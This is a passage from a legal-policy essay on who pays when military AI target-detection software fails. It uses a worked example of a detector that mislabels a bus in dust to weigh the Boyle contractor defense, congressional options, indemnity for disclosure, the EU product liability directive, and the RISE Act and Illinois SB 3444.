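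A $9 million penalty after an accident would give the builder the same incentive more cheaply, but the money would go to the army and not to the passengers. Paying for correct labels in service would encourage a different kind of gaming, because the builder could keep the software's score high by having it label nothing in poor visibility. The passengers might welcome that, but the army would object if it needed the detector to work in dust.

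### Making ignorance expensive

Congress or the Supreme Court could extend *Boyle*'s duty to warn to dangers a reasonable builder would have found. The Ninth Circuit refused to read *Boyle* that way in *Getz*, but most courts already apply a similar standard to ordinary products. In the worked example, the change would affect only a builder that never looks:

| What the builder does | Cost under the present duty | Cost if the duty covers dangers it should have found |
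|---|---|---|
| Never runs the dust test | $0.8 million | $2.0 million |
| Tests and warns the army, which uses the detector in dust anyway | $1.1 million | $1.1 million |
| Tests and repairs the detector | $1.16 million | $1.16 million |
| Tests and says nothing | $2.3 million | $2.3 million |

Never testing goes from the builder's cheapest choice to its second most expensive. Testing and warning the army becomes the cheapest, with repair costing slightly more, so the army would learn about the weakness and could decide whether to pay for a repair. If the builder skipped the test, the passengers could sue the builder without having to overcome the *Boyle* defense.

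The form listing untested conditions would undermine the rule if a court treated the word "untested" as a sufficient warning. The builder could then skip the test, mark the condition as untested and save the $0.8 million the test would have cost. To prevent this, the law would have to require a test wherever the army had said it expected to operate. Limiting the requirement to those places would also answer part of the *Boyle* majority's worry about builders having to find every defect. Hindsight would remain a danger, since jurors who have just heard about a burning bus may think any missing test was an obvious one.

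### What Congress could do about combat

*Hencely* left Congress free to protect contractors in war zones by statute. The Congressional Research Service set out several options in August 2026. Congress could do nothing and let the courts develop the rules. It could bar suits over combat activities, generally or in specified situations, and could protect even contractors that broke their contracts. It could instead protect only companies that followed specific government commands, or exclude contractors from the combat exception altogether. The last option would have a precedent, because the Federal Tort Claims Act already excludes contractors from its definition of a federal agency.

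If Congress restored the broad immunity, nobody would have to pay for the detector's failure in dust. The passengers would lose their claim against the builder because the shooting happened in combat, and the government would remain immune. The administration might favor this option, since it supported Fluor's argument that the Constitution's war powers bar such suits. The best justification for the immunity is Justice Alito's concern that trials would examine military decisions and make contractors reluctant to help in war.

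A rule that protected builders only when they followed specific commands would do more for the passengers. The builder chose the training images itself, so it would have to defend that choice. For *Boyle*, Skubisz-Gonzalez raises the similar possibility of presuming a contractor liable unless the military specifically approved its conduct. This would likely add paperwork, as builders would ask officers to sign off on every choice, and some of those signatures would mean little.

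### Indemnification in return for disclosure

Government contractors can already seek indemnification for unusually hazardous risks. A new version of this indemnity could require them to disclose all their test results and submit to an outside audit. The government would then repay what a contractor had to pay injured people, unless the contractor had hidden a result or failed the audit.

This could give the army a financial reason to prevent harm to outsiders. If it had to pay for the harm in the worked example, it would save $1.6 million by ordering $1 million of testing and repairs.

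The arrangement works only if the passengers can first win against the builder. If the *Boyle* defense blocks their claim, the army has nothing to repay, so the builder would have to give up the defense in exchange for the army's promise to repay. The payments would also have to come from the budget of the office that buys the detector, or that office would have no reason to change its plans. A builder that expects full repayment has less reason to be careful, which is why the audit matters and why it would help to leave the builder to pay the first part of any judgment.

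### Higher prices and fewer suppliers

Most of these legal changes would make builders pay more often, and industry groups expect customers to bear the cost. Bitkom (2025), a German technology association, objected to new European product liability rules that abolish Germany's cap on damages. It argued that the cap was a fair exchange for making companies liable without fault, and that removing it would raise insurance costs and then prices. DIHK (2026), which represents German chambers of commerce, warned that the new law could make Germany a less attractive place to do business.

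These forecasts come from groups whose members would pay, but prices probably would rise. A price rise alone does not mean the rule is wasteful, since in the worked example it was smaller than the uncompensated harm the rule removed. Losing suppliers would be more serious. The collapse in small-aircraft sales suggests this can happen, and an army with only one capable AI supplier could not easily replace that supplier. Limiting damages and requiring insurance would reduce the risk while still leaving money for the injured.

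### The European rule

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for deaths and injuries caused by defective products, including software, even if the injured person can't prove carelessness. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after December 8, 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, judged partly by its reasonably foreseeable use.

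Under that definition, it matters much less whether a product meets its purchase contract. If the directive covered the detector, the passengers could argue that any army would foreseeably fly in dust and that the public can expect targeting software not to mark an ordinary bus as a target. The recitals of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which explain the law's purpose, state that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A notice that nobody had tested the detector in dust would therefore not be enough to protect the builder.

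The directive has two defenses that resemble American ones. The first protects a company if the product's compliance with legal requirements caused the defect. According to the recitals, compliance must be "precisely the reason" for the defect. A score in a purchase contract is probably not a legal requirement. Even if a statute demanded a score of 95 percent in clear weather, the builder could have complied and still added dusty images, so it would be in the same position as the air conditioner manufacturer in *Boyle*.

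The second defense protects the maker of a component if the defect results from the finished product's design or from its manufacturer's instructions. Suppose a drone company built the detector into its aircraft and told the detector's builder to train only on clear-weather images. The builder could escape liability, but the drone company would have to answer for the whole aircraft. This defense normally moves responsibility to another company, whereas *Boyle* can leave the injured person with nobody to sue. That could still happen under this defense if an army assembled the drone itself, because the detector's builder could blame the army's instructions and the army could say that it never put the drone to commercial use.

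Ignorance is a weaker excuse under the directive than under *Boyle*. A company can excuse itself by ignorance only if the most advanced accessible knowledge could not have revealed the defect, whatever the company itself knew. One flight over a dusty road would have revealed this defect. The manufacturer also remains responsible for defects introduced by its own updates. It could not reduce the passengers' award by blaming the crew, because its liability does not shrink when someone else contributes to the harm.

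According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), courts are likely to find it hard to decide what counts as a defect in complex, adaptive AI. The directive eases the problem by letting a court presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that a defect is likely. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in October 2025, so AI claims outside the directive will depend largely on national law.

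It is uncertain whether the directive applies to military products. Its listed exclusions cover some nuclear accidents and noncommercial open-source software, but not weapons. By contrast, *Stellungnahme zu den Auswirkungen der Ökodesign-Verordnung*, a paper by the German defense industry association BDSV, explains that the EU's Ecodesign Regulation expressly excludes products that serve only defense or national security. This difference suggests that the directive applies to a detector sold commercially to a European army. The recitals support this reading because they include products made for publicly funded services. But no court has had the chance to decide the point under the new rules, and judges may find it hard to say how much safety the public can expect from a weapon. The directive would not apply to a detector that an American company sold to the American army for use outside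 Europe.

### Bills that exchange documents for immunity

The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, introduced by Senator Cynthia Lummis, would instead shield certain AI developers from civil suits. According to PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th)*, the shield covers errors made when licensed professionals use AI to serve their clients. The developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification, and explain the system's limits and failure modes to those professionals. Particle.news' *Lummis Introduces RISE Act to Shield AI Developers From Lawsuits* adds that the developer would have to update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or finding a significant failure, and that reckless or fraudulent developers would get no protection.

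An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would shield developers of the most advanced models from liability for "critical harms" that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a transparency report (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026). OpenAI supported the bill and said its approach would reduce the risk of serious harm. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, told Fortune (2026) that the bill set "a very weak requirement" in return for "near total protection from liability."

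Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. PolicySoup listed the RISE Act as still in a Senate committee in June, and an August tracker of selected federal AI bills did not list it among enacted laws (Steptoe, 2026). The last recorded action on the Illinois bill was a committee referral on February 18, and Illinois enacted the audit law instead.

Both bills would create the same incentive as *Boyle*, and in the worked example they would strengthen it. A developer with complete immunity would pay nothing for accidents, so the dust test would cost it $0.3 million and save it nothing. The RISE Act would also give developers a reason not to look for failures, because finding one would start the 30-day deadline for publishing it. The recklessness exception might apply to a company that ignored an obvious danger, but injured people would have to prove what its managers were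 thinking.

The RISE Act is easier to justify in medicine than it would be in war. A doctor who reads the model card can refuse to use the software, and a patient can sue a doctor who uses it carelessly, so the bill leaves someone responsible. Its wording probably wouldn't cover a military crew, but if Congress copied the idea for defense, responsibility would pass to an army that the passengers cannot sue.

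A different kind of safe harbor could avoid this. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes proposals under which the government would certify AI systems and protect compliant companies from most lawsuits. Companies would be strictly liable for harm caused by uncertified systems, and insurance would be compulsory. A certificate that covered the whole detector based on its clear-weather score would again give the builder no reason to test in dust. If the certificate covered only the conditions an outsider had tested, the builder would be protected in clear weather but fully liable in dust, and the $1 million of dust work would pay for itself.

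The builder would object that it can't stop an army from flying in dust. To meet that objection, the contract could require the army to indemnify the builder whenever the army used the detector outside the certified conditions. The passengers could then sue the builder, and the army, which chose to fly, would cover the damages.
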